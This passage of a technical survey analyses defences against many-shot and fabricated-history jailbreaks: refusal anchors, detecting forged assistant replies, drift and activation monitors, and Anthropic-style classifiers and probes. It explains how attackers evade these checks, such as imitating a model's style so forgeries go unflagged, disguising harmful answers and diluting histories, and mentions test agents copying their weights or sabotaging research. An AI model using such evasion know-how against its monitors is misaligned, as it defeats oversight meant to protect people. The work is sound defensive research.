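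The drift that Chen and colleagues observed suggests that J-Anchor might fail on the histories that change the model most. After 16 demonstrations, a harmful request already looked harmless in the activations of the same Llama model that Yang and colleagues used. If the refusal score at the anchor had fallen to 0.3 and the harmfulness score to 0.5, the gate would stay closed and J-Anchor would do nothing.

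This outcome isn't certain. The two studies read the activations in different ways, and the harmfulness signal outlasted the refusal signal during reply prefills. Because J-Anchor uses the higher of the two scores, it might still work if the history weakened only the refusal signal. Researchers could check this by recording both scores at the final role tag after 1, 16, 64 and 256 fabricated exchanges.

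Taking the anchor from earlier in the history would not help much. The first assistant tag comes before any fabricated reply, so those replies can't affect its scores, but the scores reflect only the first request. An attacker could make that request harmless, and the anchor would then contain no information about the final request.

A better option would be to run the final request by itself through the model, record the scores, and use them as the anchor for the full conversation. This would take one extra pass over a short text, however long the history is. It resembles consistency training, except that it compares the clean and altered prompts when the model answers.

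However, many requests make little sense alone. "Now do the same for the second one" has a harmless anchor no matter what "the second one" refers to, so an attacker could put the harmful details in the history and end with a request like that. Context can also make an alarming question legitimate, as when a nurse asks about lethal doses after a long discussion of a patient's medication. An anchor that ignored the discussion could push the model to refuse.

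The provider could instead keep all the user's messages for the extra pass and remove only the assistant's. This would preserve the nurse's explanation and the attacker's details while excluding every fabricated reply. The pass would take more compute as the conversation grew, and requests that refer to an earlier answer, such as "make that shorter", would no longer have anything to refer to. A series of harmful user messages would also remain and could affect the anchor even without the replies.

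## Detecting foreign text and drift in the model's earlier replies

A provider can also inspect the history before the model answers and, if something looks wrong, refuse the request or apply a stricter safeguard, for example. A longer history could make forgery easier to detect, because 300 forged replies contain more evidence than one, but it could also lead to more false alarms, because a detector that examines 300 honest replies has 300 chances to make a mistake.

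### Three targets

A detector can look for foreign text (replies the model did not write), drift (a change in the replies or activations as the conversation goes on), or replies that breach the provider's policy, whoever wrote them. Each can occur without the others.

| Conversation | Foreign text | Drift | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes three sample replies to show the model a format | Yes | No | No |
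| During a long, honest conversation about its own nature, the model slowly takes on a mystical tone | No | Yes | No |
| The model answers a dangerous question in the first exchange | No | No | Yes |
| An attacker writes 300 harmful replies, all in the same manner | Yes | Not in the text | Yes |

A monitor that compares later replies with earlier ones will find no drift in the attacker's 300 replies, because the last is like the first. The model's activations may still change as it reads them, as they did in the experiments behind SafeEnd. But in those experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the final request fixed. When a monitor is running, the request changes at every turn, so the monitor has to separate the effect of the history from that of the request.

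Foreign text isn't proof of an attack either, because even a perfect detector of it would also flag developers' sample replies and conversations that began with another company's model. Harmful-content classifiers avoid this problem because they check for breaches directly, but they have other problems.

### How well models recognise their own replies

To measure prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues asked models about trivial preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful topics because a model that rejects a harmful forged reply may be reacting to the harm rather than the forgery. They generated 1,527 questions and, for each model, kept only those where it made the same choice in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

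The researchers then attributed to the model a preference it did not have. They forged the beginning of its reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. The first two are reply prefills, and only the third is a fabricated turn.

To measure detection, they asked the model, after it had answered, whether somebody had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to say "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the final answer departed from the forged preference. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5.

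| Outcome | Forged reasoning | Forged opening words | Forged earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the forgery | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| Flagged it but still followed the forged preference | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Rejected the preference without flagging the forgery | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Flagged the forgery when the forger imitated the model's style | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own untouched text as foreign in this test, a false positive rate of 0%. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of forged text that the model flags and the share of genuine text that it accepts. A model that accepted all text as its own would score 50%. Opus 4.5 scores (9 + 100)/2, or about 55%, on forged earlier replies, and between 55% and 68% across the three kinds of tampering.

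Opus 4.5 therefore flags fabricated turns less often than any other kind of forgery. It rejected the forged preference in about a third of cases, far more often than it flagged the forged reply. Across the eight models in this part of the study, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

The gap between resistance and detection widened in a further test with statements about power-seeking and moral judgements. Opus 4.5's resistance to forged reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it usually blamed the question or described the forged position as its own mistake. A model could therefore refuse to continue a harmful history and still tell the provider that it had written every word, so this kind of resistance protects against the attack but can't be used to detect it.

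### Style, and forgers who imitate it

In the tests above, the researchers had the tested model write the forged text itself, arguing for the option it normally rejects. They also had four other models reword the text without changing its argument. Rewording made the odds of Opus 4.5 flagging the text 4.7 times as high. Arguing against the model's real preference, instead of for it, made them only 1.7 times as high. But arguing against the preference made the odds of resistance 32 times as high, while rewording had little or no effect on them.

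If rewording had the same effect on every kind of tampering, it would raise detection of a forged earlier reply from 9% to about 30%. An attacker who writes the history with another model and takes no further care may therefore be caught more than 9% of the time. But this depends heavily on the model under attack. Rewording did not change how often Gemini 3 Flash flagged forgeries. When the researchers rewrote the forged text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of it and DeepSeek V3 flagged none.

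A careful attacker can do much better than you would expect from the 9%. When the forger first saw five of the model's genuine answers, Opus 4.5 stopped flagging forged earlier replies, and the share of forged reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged fell from 89% to 4%. Anyone with API access can collect five genuine answers for very little money.

When Opus 4.5 flagged a forged earlier reply, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 69% of cases and a contradiction with the answer it had just given in 50%. The second cue is missing when a long prefill works, because the model then continues the forged pattern instead of contradicting it.

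Letting the model reason before it decides, or explaining how the attack works, raised balanced accuracy in detecting forged earlier replies to between 69% and 72%. A warning in the system prompt raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But it also raised the share of answers that counted as resistance from 1% to 12% in untouched conversations with an earlier reply, apparently because it made the model doubt positions that really were its own.

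### Tests on longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues also used transcripts of AI agents, including a set of 500 synthetic ones in which an agent misbehaves, for instance by copying its own weights or sabotaging research. The researchers cut each transcript in its last quarter and let the model continue. When asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. That is much higher than 9%, but the test included no genuine transcripts of the same kind, so its false positive rate is unknown. The model may have disowned the messages because they described misconduct.

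The harmless transcripts do have such a comparison, and the results are erratic. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding tasks but 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74% on the same two sets. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly every coding transcript as not its own, including most of those it had completed successfully itself.

Some models seem to have relied on cues other than authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered the whole thought process. In another case, the test software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages, and when the researchers removed them, the share of chats it disowned fell from 34% to 10%. An attacker who builds a message list by hand doesn't have to leave such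 traces.

To rule out differences between tasks, the researchers replaced one assistant reply in each of 198 ordinary conversations and had 14 models judge the same material. The models estimated how likely it was that the reply came from a different source than the conversation's other assistant messages. Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80 and GPT-4o 0.43. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen replaced reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen original one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. A provider that wanted to use this ability would have to explicitly ask the model to look for replaced replies.

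This test depends on contrast within the conversation. In one example, the assistant chats casually about crime in a neighbourhood until a forged reply gives a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 85% and cited the change in style. If an attacker forges every reply in the same style, none stands out, and the correct answer to "same source as the others?" is yes. A forged style can also spread quickly. When Sonnet 4 simply continued this conversation, it wrote in the formal style of the forged reply.

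None of these experiments measures how detection changes with the number of forged turns. The preference tests and the 198 conversations used one forged reply each. The agents' transcripts contain many foreign messages, but the researchers did not vary the number. They could extend the preference test by placing 1, 10, 100 and 300 forged answers from one forger before the final question. Alternatively, the provider could sign genuine replies, which would establish authorship without asking the model.

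### Monitors that follow the text

Drift monitors ignore authorship and look at how the conversation moves. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, convert each whole message into a single embedding, so that similar messages lie close together. A conversation then becomes a path from one point to the next. If v₁ to v_N are the points, two of the basic measures are:

path length L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_(N−1)‖

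directness = ‖v_N − v₁‖ / L

If a conversation's messages lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, its path length is 3 and its directness is 1. If they lie at 0, 1, 0 and 1, the path length is still 3 but the directness is 0.33. The idea is that an attacker who persuades a model step by step has to move the conversation in a particular direction, and this movement may be visible before any single message looks dangerous. Other measures include the longest run of steps in which a coordinate never rises.

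An automated attacker held 7,525 conversations with four models, using the gradual persuasion method Crescendo and a limit of eight turns. A simple classifier separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.99, but nearly all of this separation came from conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average, so a measure that grows with the number of turns was enough to tell them apart.

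Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. In the best configuration, the classifier caught 68% of the attacks that would succeed, but only 32% of the conversations it flagged were successful attacks. Since 21.9% of the attacks in this set succeeded, it must also have flagged about 40% of the failed ones. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a classifier for harmful content, had an AUROC of 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four.

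These error rates don't measure how often honest users would be flagged, because every conversation in the study was an attack. A provider would hardly mind flagging a failed attack, but flagging a student who asks harder and harder chemistry questions would be a mistake. The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) is better suited to measuring this, because its 8,182 safe conversations include synthetic ones that run long, change topic or become more complex without any harmful aim. Some of its artificial attacks escalate over 9 to 32 turns, which makes them several times as long as those in *PsychoPass* but at most about a tenth as long as a 300-turn conversation.

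The path of a long prefill probably looks different from the path of gradual persuasion. In the 2024 study, the demonstrations covered unrelated topics in random order, so the path would jump back and forth with no consistent direction, much like that of a person who asks a chatbot about whatever comes to mind. The path would be unusually long, but a provider can detect that by counting messages, without using embeddings.

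### Monitors that follow activations

Other researchers look for drift inside the model. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct pointed in a direction associated with refusing. The value was 2.35 when they asked a harmful question directly. In their multi-turn attack, which ran for at most seven turns, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

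They describe this as a steady decay that pushes the model away from refusal. However, about 94% of the fall lies between the direct question and the first turn of the attack. The direct question is a separate prompt outside the attack conversation, so a monitor would measure only 0.13, 0.08 and −0.008. This change is small, and Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also have low values. A single threshold would therefore flag honest users.

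They propose a monitor that raises an alarm only if the refusal signal keeps falling while the model's output becomes more closely tied to the names and details of an assumed role. They say harmless conversations do not show both signs together, but they did not build the monitor or measure any error rates. A long prefill made of plain questions and answers needs no role, so it might never produce the second sign.

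Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, track a broader property, namely how far the model has moved from its usual persona. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 answers and averaged the activations. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

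A reply's position on this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant persona. The models stayed near the assistant end when answering coding and how-to questions, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own inner workings. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

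Lu and colleagues correct drift by pushing the model's activations back to the edge of their normal range along the axis whenever they leave it. They call this activation capping and report that it reduced harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable. It resembles the methods that restore a lost refusal signal, but it protects the persona in general. False alarms also do less harm than they would with a block, because the user still gets an answer.

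These results are less encouraging for detecting attacks, because drift can occur when no one is attacking and an attack may not cause this kind of drift. The fabricated assistant in a long prefill can be polite, well organised and eager to help, and differ from the real one only in what it helps with, so its replies might stay near the assistant end of the axis throughout. A history full of insults would probably move the model further from that end.

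*TrajGuard* (2026) reports that the model's activations often look harmless at the end of a jailbreak prompt, but move towards a region typical of harmful text as the model writes its reply. A monitor that tracks this movement judges only the new reply, so 300 earlier turns do not give it 300 chances of a false alarm. The history could still affect how soon the movement begins.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

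A uniform history defeats a monitor that compares the end of a conversation with its beginning. It doesn't necessarily defeat one that compares each turn with a fixed reference, such as typical harmless turns. One classical method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up weak evidence over time:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0

Here ℓᵢ is the evidence from turn i, positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like an honest one. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and evidence of 0.5 per turn, the alarm would come at the tenth turn, whether or not the conversation changed. If every turn is honest and contributes −0.2, G stays at zero.

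*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a monitor with this rule on open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. It caught only 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks. The attackers had split a harmful goal into questions that each looked harmless, so the evidence from each turn never became consistently positive and did not accumulate.

Such a monitor should detect openly harmful demonstrations much more easily. Each demonstration in the 2024 study was harmful on its own, although Pratap and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking as an attack whose intent shows only across the whole conversation. An attacker who knew about the monitor might switch to milder demonstrations. On some Llama models, harmless exchanges weakened the safeguards as much as harmful ones, so the switch might not make the attack much less effective.

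### What happens to the errors at 300 turns

Suppose that a detector judges every reply separately, that its errors are independent, and that one flagged reply is enough to raise an alarm. If the chance of flagging any one reply is p, the chance of at least one flag in n replies is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 9% that Opus 4.5 flagged, treated as a rate per forged reply, and to two invented false alarm rates.

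| Replies | Forged history noticed, 9% per reply | Honest conversation flagged, 0.1% per reply | Honest conversation flagged, 1% per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 26% | 95% |

Over hundreds of replies, even a weak detector can therefore catch almost every forgery, but a small false alarm rate per reply leads it to flag too many honest conversations. To flag no more than 1% of honest conversations with 300 replies, the detector could raise at most one false alarm in about 30,000 replies. Wang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 0%, but that can't establish that the true rate is this low. If they tested about 650 untouched conversations for each kind of tampering, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.46%. At that rate per reply, 75% of honest 300-reply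 conversations would contain at least one false alarm.

The provider could wait for more than one flag before acting. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest conversation of 300 replies produces three flags on average, and ten or more only about 0.1% of the time. With a 9% detection rate, a forged history of the same length produces 27 on average and almost always at least ten. If errors were independent, longer histories would favour the defender.

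The model's chances of detecting each forged reply in a history probably aren't independent. One attacker usually writes all 300 replies in one style, and whatever hides one tends to hide the others. Suppose the model has an 18% chance of flagging each reply from half of all forgers, and never flags replies from the other half. The average is still 9% per reply, but the model notices only 43% of forged histories after ten replies and can never notice more than 50%. In the extreme case, the model always recognises 9% of forgers and never the rest, so 300 forged replies are no easier to catch than one. The 9% comes from tests with a single forged reply, so we can't tell from it which of these cases is closer to the truth.

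Imitation weakens detection more, because it lowers the chance that each forged reply will be flagged. When the forger copied Opus 4.5's style from five samples, the model flagged 0% of forged earlier replies, the same rate as for genuine ones. If the two rates really are equal, flags can't distinguish forged replies from genuine ones, no matter how many replies are checked or how the flags are counted.

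Detectors can raise many false alarms even on ordinary test conversations. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector that reads the user's messages and flags a conversation if any turn looks like part of a jailbreak. When it judged each message alone, it flagged 51% of the harmless conversations and missed 6% of the harmful ones. When it also read the user's earlier messages, those rates fell to 22% and 4%. Context can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but a 22% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a defence that blocks requests.

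False alarms are also likely to cluster. If a few conversations cause most of them, they will affect a smaller share of honest conversations than the table suggests, but the same people will be flagged repeatedly. If the monitor looks for drift, those people may include distressed users who talk to the model for a long time.

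## Classifiers that read the conversation and the reply

The monitors in the previous section look for foreign text or drift in the history, but a provider can also check the model's next reply. In a long prefill, the attacker wrote all the earlier turns, so only the new reply can give him information he didn't already have. Hubinger was relying on safeguards that check replies when he said that Anthropic's classifiers were robust to prefill.

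### What each classifier sees

Classifiers for harmful content differ in what they read, and this determines when they can stop a reply.

| Classifier | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation up to the latest request | Before the model answers |
| Output | The reply alone | While the model writes, or before the user sees the finished reply |
| Exchange | The conversation and the reply together | Before the model answers, and while it writes |

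A classifier that runs while the model writes can cut the reply off, but the user may already have read the beginning. Holding the reply back until it is complete avoids this but makes the user wait longer.

Anthropic's first system combined an input classifier with an output classifier, both trained on examples that language models had generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and restricted content. According to the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the target questions. This version refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version did about as well in automated tests, with a 0.38% increase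 in refusals.

### Why the length of the history might not matter

Hubinger didn't explain his reasoning, but his argument is probably that a long prefill works by getting the model to continue a pattern, which wouldn't work on a classifier because it scores text instead of continuing it. The attacker learns nothing harmful unless it appears in the reply, where the classifier can catch it regardless of how the model was led to write it.

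An output classifier reads only the reply, so it gives the same words the same score after one fabricated turn or after 300. If it misses 2% of harmful replies, the attack success rate is only 2% even when a long history makes the model comply every time. No training method in the earlier sections has been shown to provide such a limit.

The argument also assumes that the classifier covers the type of harm in question. Anthropic's rules for these classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover insults or deception, which Anil and colleagues also elicited with many-shot jailbreaking.

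The other assumption is that the 2% stays constant as the history grows. A longer history can't change the score of a given reply, but it may change which replies the model writes, and some replies are harder to recognise than others.

### Harm that is visible only in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's older classifier design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless text and has the model piece it together, so the input classifier misses it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent words for sensitive chemicals, so the output classifier can't interpret the answer without seeing the request.

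Both kinds of attack make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

A long fabricated history could show the model many examples of disguised replies, so that it disguises its own more reliably. The output classifier would then receive more disguised replies as the history grew, even though the history isn't part of its input.

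Several replies can also be harmful together even if none is dangerous alone. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) therefore argues that a detector has to take the dialogue history into account.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time along with the conversation. This often exposes reconstruction attacks, because the model starts to reassemble the fragments in its reply.

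Reading the conversation along with the reply removes the blind spot, but it weakens the argument that length doesn't matter, since the classifier now reads all 300 fabricated turns. If those turns are openly harmful, the extra length should help the defender, because the classifier has 300 chances to detect the attack before the model writes anything. Harmless turns are harder to handle because they can weaken the model's safeguards and dilute the harmful text that the classifier has to find. A classifier with a smaller context window than the protected model would also have to drop part of the history, possibly the part that explains how the harmful content is disguised.

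The exchange classifier might also be vulnerable to the attack. Anthropic made it by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model that can learn from examples in its prompt. Training it to score conversations probably makes it much harder to manipulate than a chat model, but this hypothesis needs to be tested on long inputs. Running an output classifier alongside it would keep one check that the history can't influence. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination but, for simplicity, tested the exchange classifier without an output classifier.

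### Two stages and a probe

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Anthropic added a first stage that uses less compute, screens all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a second, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because flagged exchanges are only checked again by the second classifier. In this version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

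The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a small formula that reads the activations of the protected model. At each token t, it calculates:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t contains the activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z_t means the text looks more harmful. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

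During training, they averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't raise an alarm. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. They therefore weighted each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. If the beginning scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the beginning gets about a thousandth of the later passage's weight.

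When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests on to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

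For long prefills, the probe is a more doubtful choice than a separate classifier because it depends on the model that the history is meant to influence. Anthropic says the activations reflect that a request seems harmful before Claude has formulated a response. But if a long history caused the kind of drift that Chen and colleagues observed, the probe's score might stay below the threshold, and the separate classifier would never read the exchange. Even when an exchange passes the threshold, the probe has more than half the weight in the final score, so a probe score of −3 and a classifier score of 3 would give −0.3.

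This may not happen in practice. Chen and colleagues measured only the end of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe also monitors every token of the reply, which is where *TrajGuard* checks for harm. The probe averages over only a short stretch of text, so 300 harmless turns can't dilute the average, although they can still change the activations used to compute it. Anthropic could test this by recording the probe's scores for the same harmful reply after histories of different lengths.

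### What the red-teaming covered

Anthropic gave red-teamers API access and eight questions about weapons, and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, and those answers are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives the compute needed to run each design relative to the older one.

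| System | Running cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and fairly certain. The evidence on security is weaker because so few high-risk jailbreaks were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

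Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the two-stage version without a probe refused less than the production system. Refusals have therefore fallen less since 2025 than the comparison suggests, although the figures come from different periods and partly from different models.

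None of the published results separates attacks by the number of fabricated turns. That includes the results for the 2025 design, since the first row of the table is Anthropic's own implementation of it. Cunningham and colleagues give a length only for the roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges they used to compare probes, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in that collection. A history of 300 fabricated exchanges would fit within the 20,000-token limit only if they averaged no more than about 67 tokens each, and the paper doesn't mention any attack like that.

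If participants could submit fabricated turns, they had good reason to try long histories. With prizes this large and this many attempts, they would probably have found more than one high-risk jailbreak if long histories were an easy way to produce them. This is some evidence for Hubinger's view, but it can't replace measurements at 10, 100 and 300 turns.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

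An exchange classifier asks whether the current exchange is harmful. TurnGate, a monitor that Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose, is meant to find the earliest reply that would complete a dangerous capability. It reads the delivered history, the latest request and the finished candidate reply, and then passes or blocks the reply before the user sees it. The turn it should block is:

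t* = the first turn t at which the history, the request and the candidate reply are together sufficient for the harmful goal

If no turn meets this condition, t* is infinite and every reply should pass. The candidate reply matters because the same questions can be safe if the model gives only general guidance but dangerous if it supplies the missing details. The monitor isn't given the user's goal and has to judge from the conversation.

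To train it, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions. When the model refused, the attacker could go back and try another route. One language model judged when the conversation had revealed enough information to achieve the goal, and a second checked the labels. The researchers also included 400 harmless goals with similar vocabulary and generated 20 conversations for each goal, or 16,000 in total. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first on the correct decision at each turn and then with reinforcement learning that penalised blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

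On conversations about goals that were not in the training data, the results were as follows.

| Monitor | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
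| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, though it stopped half of those too early. A classifier trained on whole-conversation labels caught more of them, but its rate of false blocks was more than twice as high. TurnGate did worse outside its training domain, missing 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks after training only on chemistry. When an attacker adapted to its decisions, 26% of attacks succeeded in the first round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds.

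TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless test conversations, but these were deliberately difficult, so it would block a smaller share of ordinary users' conversations. The rate would rise with length, however. If the test conversations had three turns, like the examples in the paper, and errors were independent across turns, TurnGate would block 84% of equally sensitive conversations with 30 turns. Shen and colleagues required at least two turns, report no maximum, and list longer conversations as future work.

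The rule also assumes that the monitor checked every earlier reply before the user received it, but in a long prefill it has checked none of them. If the fabricated replies already contain enough for the harmful goal, the rule places t* in text the attacker wrote, before the model has told the attacker anything. In practice, TurnGate would make one decision, about the real request and the candidate reply. This may be easier than the decisions in its tests, since the final request in many-shot jailbreaking is usually harmful even when read alone. But a small model would have to make it after a history perhaps a hundred times as long as the paper's examples.

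### Adding up risk across turns

THRD, from Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, needs no training and gives each turn a risk score. A language model first rates the current request R from 1 to 5. A second check reads the history and judges it safe or unsafe, and a third judges whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. Leaving out a small adjustment for trends, the score at turn i is:

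F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αH² + βE²)

H is a fixed number γ if the history check reported a problem at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. E is defined the same way for the reply check. At a score of 2 or below, the model answers normally. Between 2 and 3.5, it answers under extra safety instructions. Above 3.5, the system refuses this request and every later one.

With α and β set to 1 and γ set to 2, a request rated 2 after a clean history scores 2, and the model answers it. If both checks have reported a problem, the same request scores 2 + 0.75 × 2.83, about 4.1, and the system refuses. The term in brackets shrinks as R rises, so the history matters most when the current request looks innocent.

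Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against two automated attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. THRD cut the attacks' success rates from between 73% and 100% to between 0.2% and 4.0%. It also raised the refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama.

The longest attacks whose length the paper reports had seven turns, and THRD detected most of them at the second turn. Ma and colleagues expect that it may work less well when attackers spread their intent over much longer conversations.

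The formula accumulates very little risk, even though the method is meant to accumulate it. With the invented values above, the history can never add more than 2.83 points, whether there have been three suspicious turns or 300. Only the language model that reads the history can take the larger number into account, and it must answer "safe" or "unsafe". *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises both THRD and TurnGate for reducing the conversation to a single score. It cites an analysis showing that an average of per-turn risk is inadequate. For example, with one dangerous turn among 300, the average would be close to zero. Neither method takes such an average, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The loss of detail in THRD's two yes-or-no judgements is a better reason for concern.

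The trend adjustment could wrongly penalise long, honest conversations. It adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, which under the paper's formula includes a score that stays the same. A user whose requests all rate 2 would therefore move into the middle range at the third turn. XSTest consists of single questions, so it tests neither this penalty nor the rule that one refusal ends the conversation permanently.

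An attacker using a long prefill needs only one real reply. THRD's reply check can't stop that reply, because the check runs after the user has received it and affects only the next turn. The provider could run the checks on the fabricated turns first, and openly harmful turns should then raise the score. The check apparently doesn't need a steady escalation, which a long prefill in random order wouldn't have. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before running the check, Tempest's success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama.

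### The cost of reading the history again

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads one exchange at the first turn, two at the second, and so on. If each exchange has m tokens, the total after n turns is:

m · (1 + 2 + … + n) = m · n(n + 1)/2

The total therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table's figures are calculated for 200-token exchanges. In the middle column, the monitor reads a 500-token summary and the newest exchange.

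| Exchanges | Reread everything | Running summary | Process each token once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 tokens | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1.01 million | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 9.03 million | 210,000 | 60,000 |

This overhead falls mainly on honest users with long conversations. An attacker who sends 300 fabricated exchanges in one request makes the monitor read those roughly 60,000 tokens only once. Even in short conversations, THRD's checks took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, using a single consumer graphics card. The history check accounted for most of that time.

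A monitor that rereads the whole conversation discards nothing, but the surrounding text can dilute the harmful content, and the conversation may not fit in the monitor's context window. A running summary keeps the input short, but it is written before the harmful purpose is clear, so it may omit a fragment or an odd choice of words that becomes important 100 turns later. A fabricated history also comes with no earlier summary, so the provider has to process all of it at least once.

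Shen and colleagues tried a simple version in which Qwen3-4B summarised the conversation before a safety classifier judged it. Llama Guard's miss rate hardly changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.0%. Qwen's own safety classifier got slightly worse, with misses rising from 78.8% to 81.5% and false blocks from 13.7% to 17.3%. Both classifiers had done badly on the full text, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a good monitor would lose by reading a summary instead.

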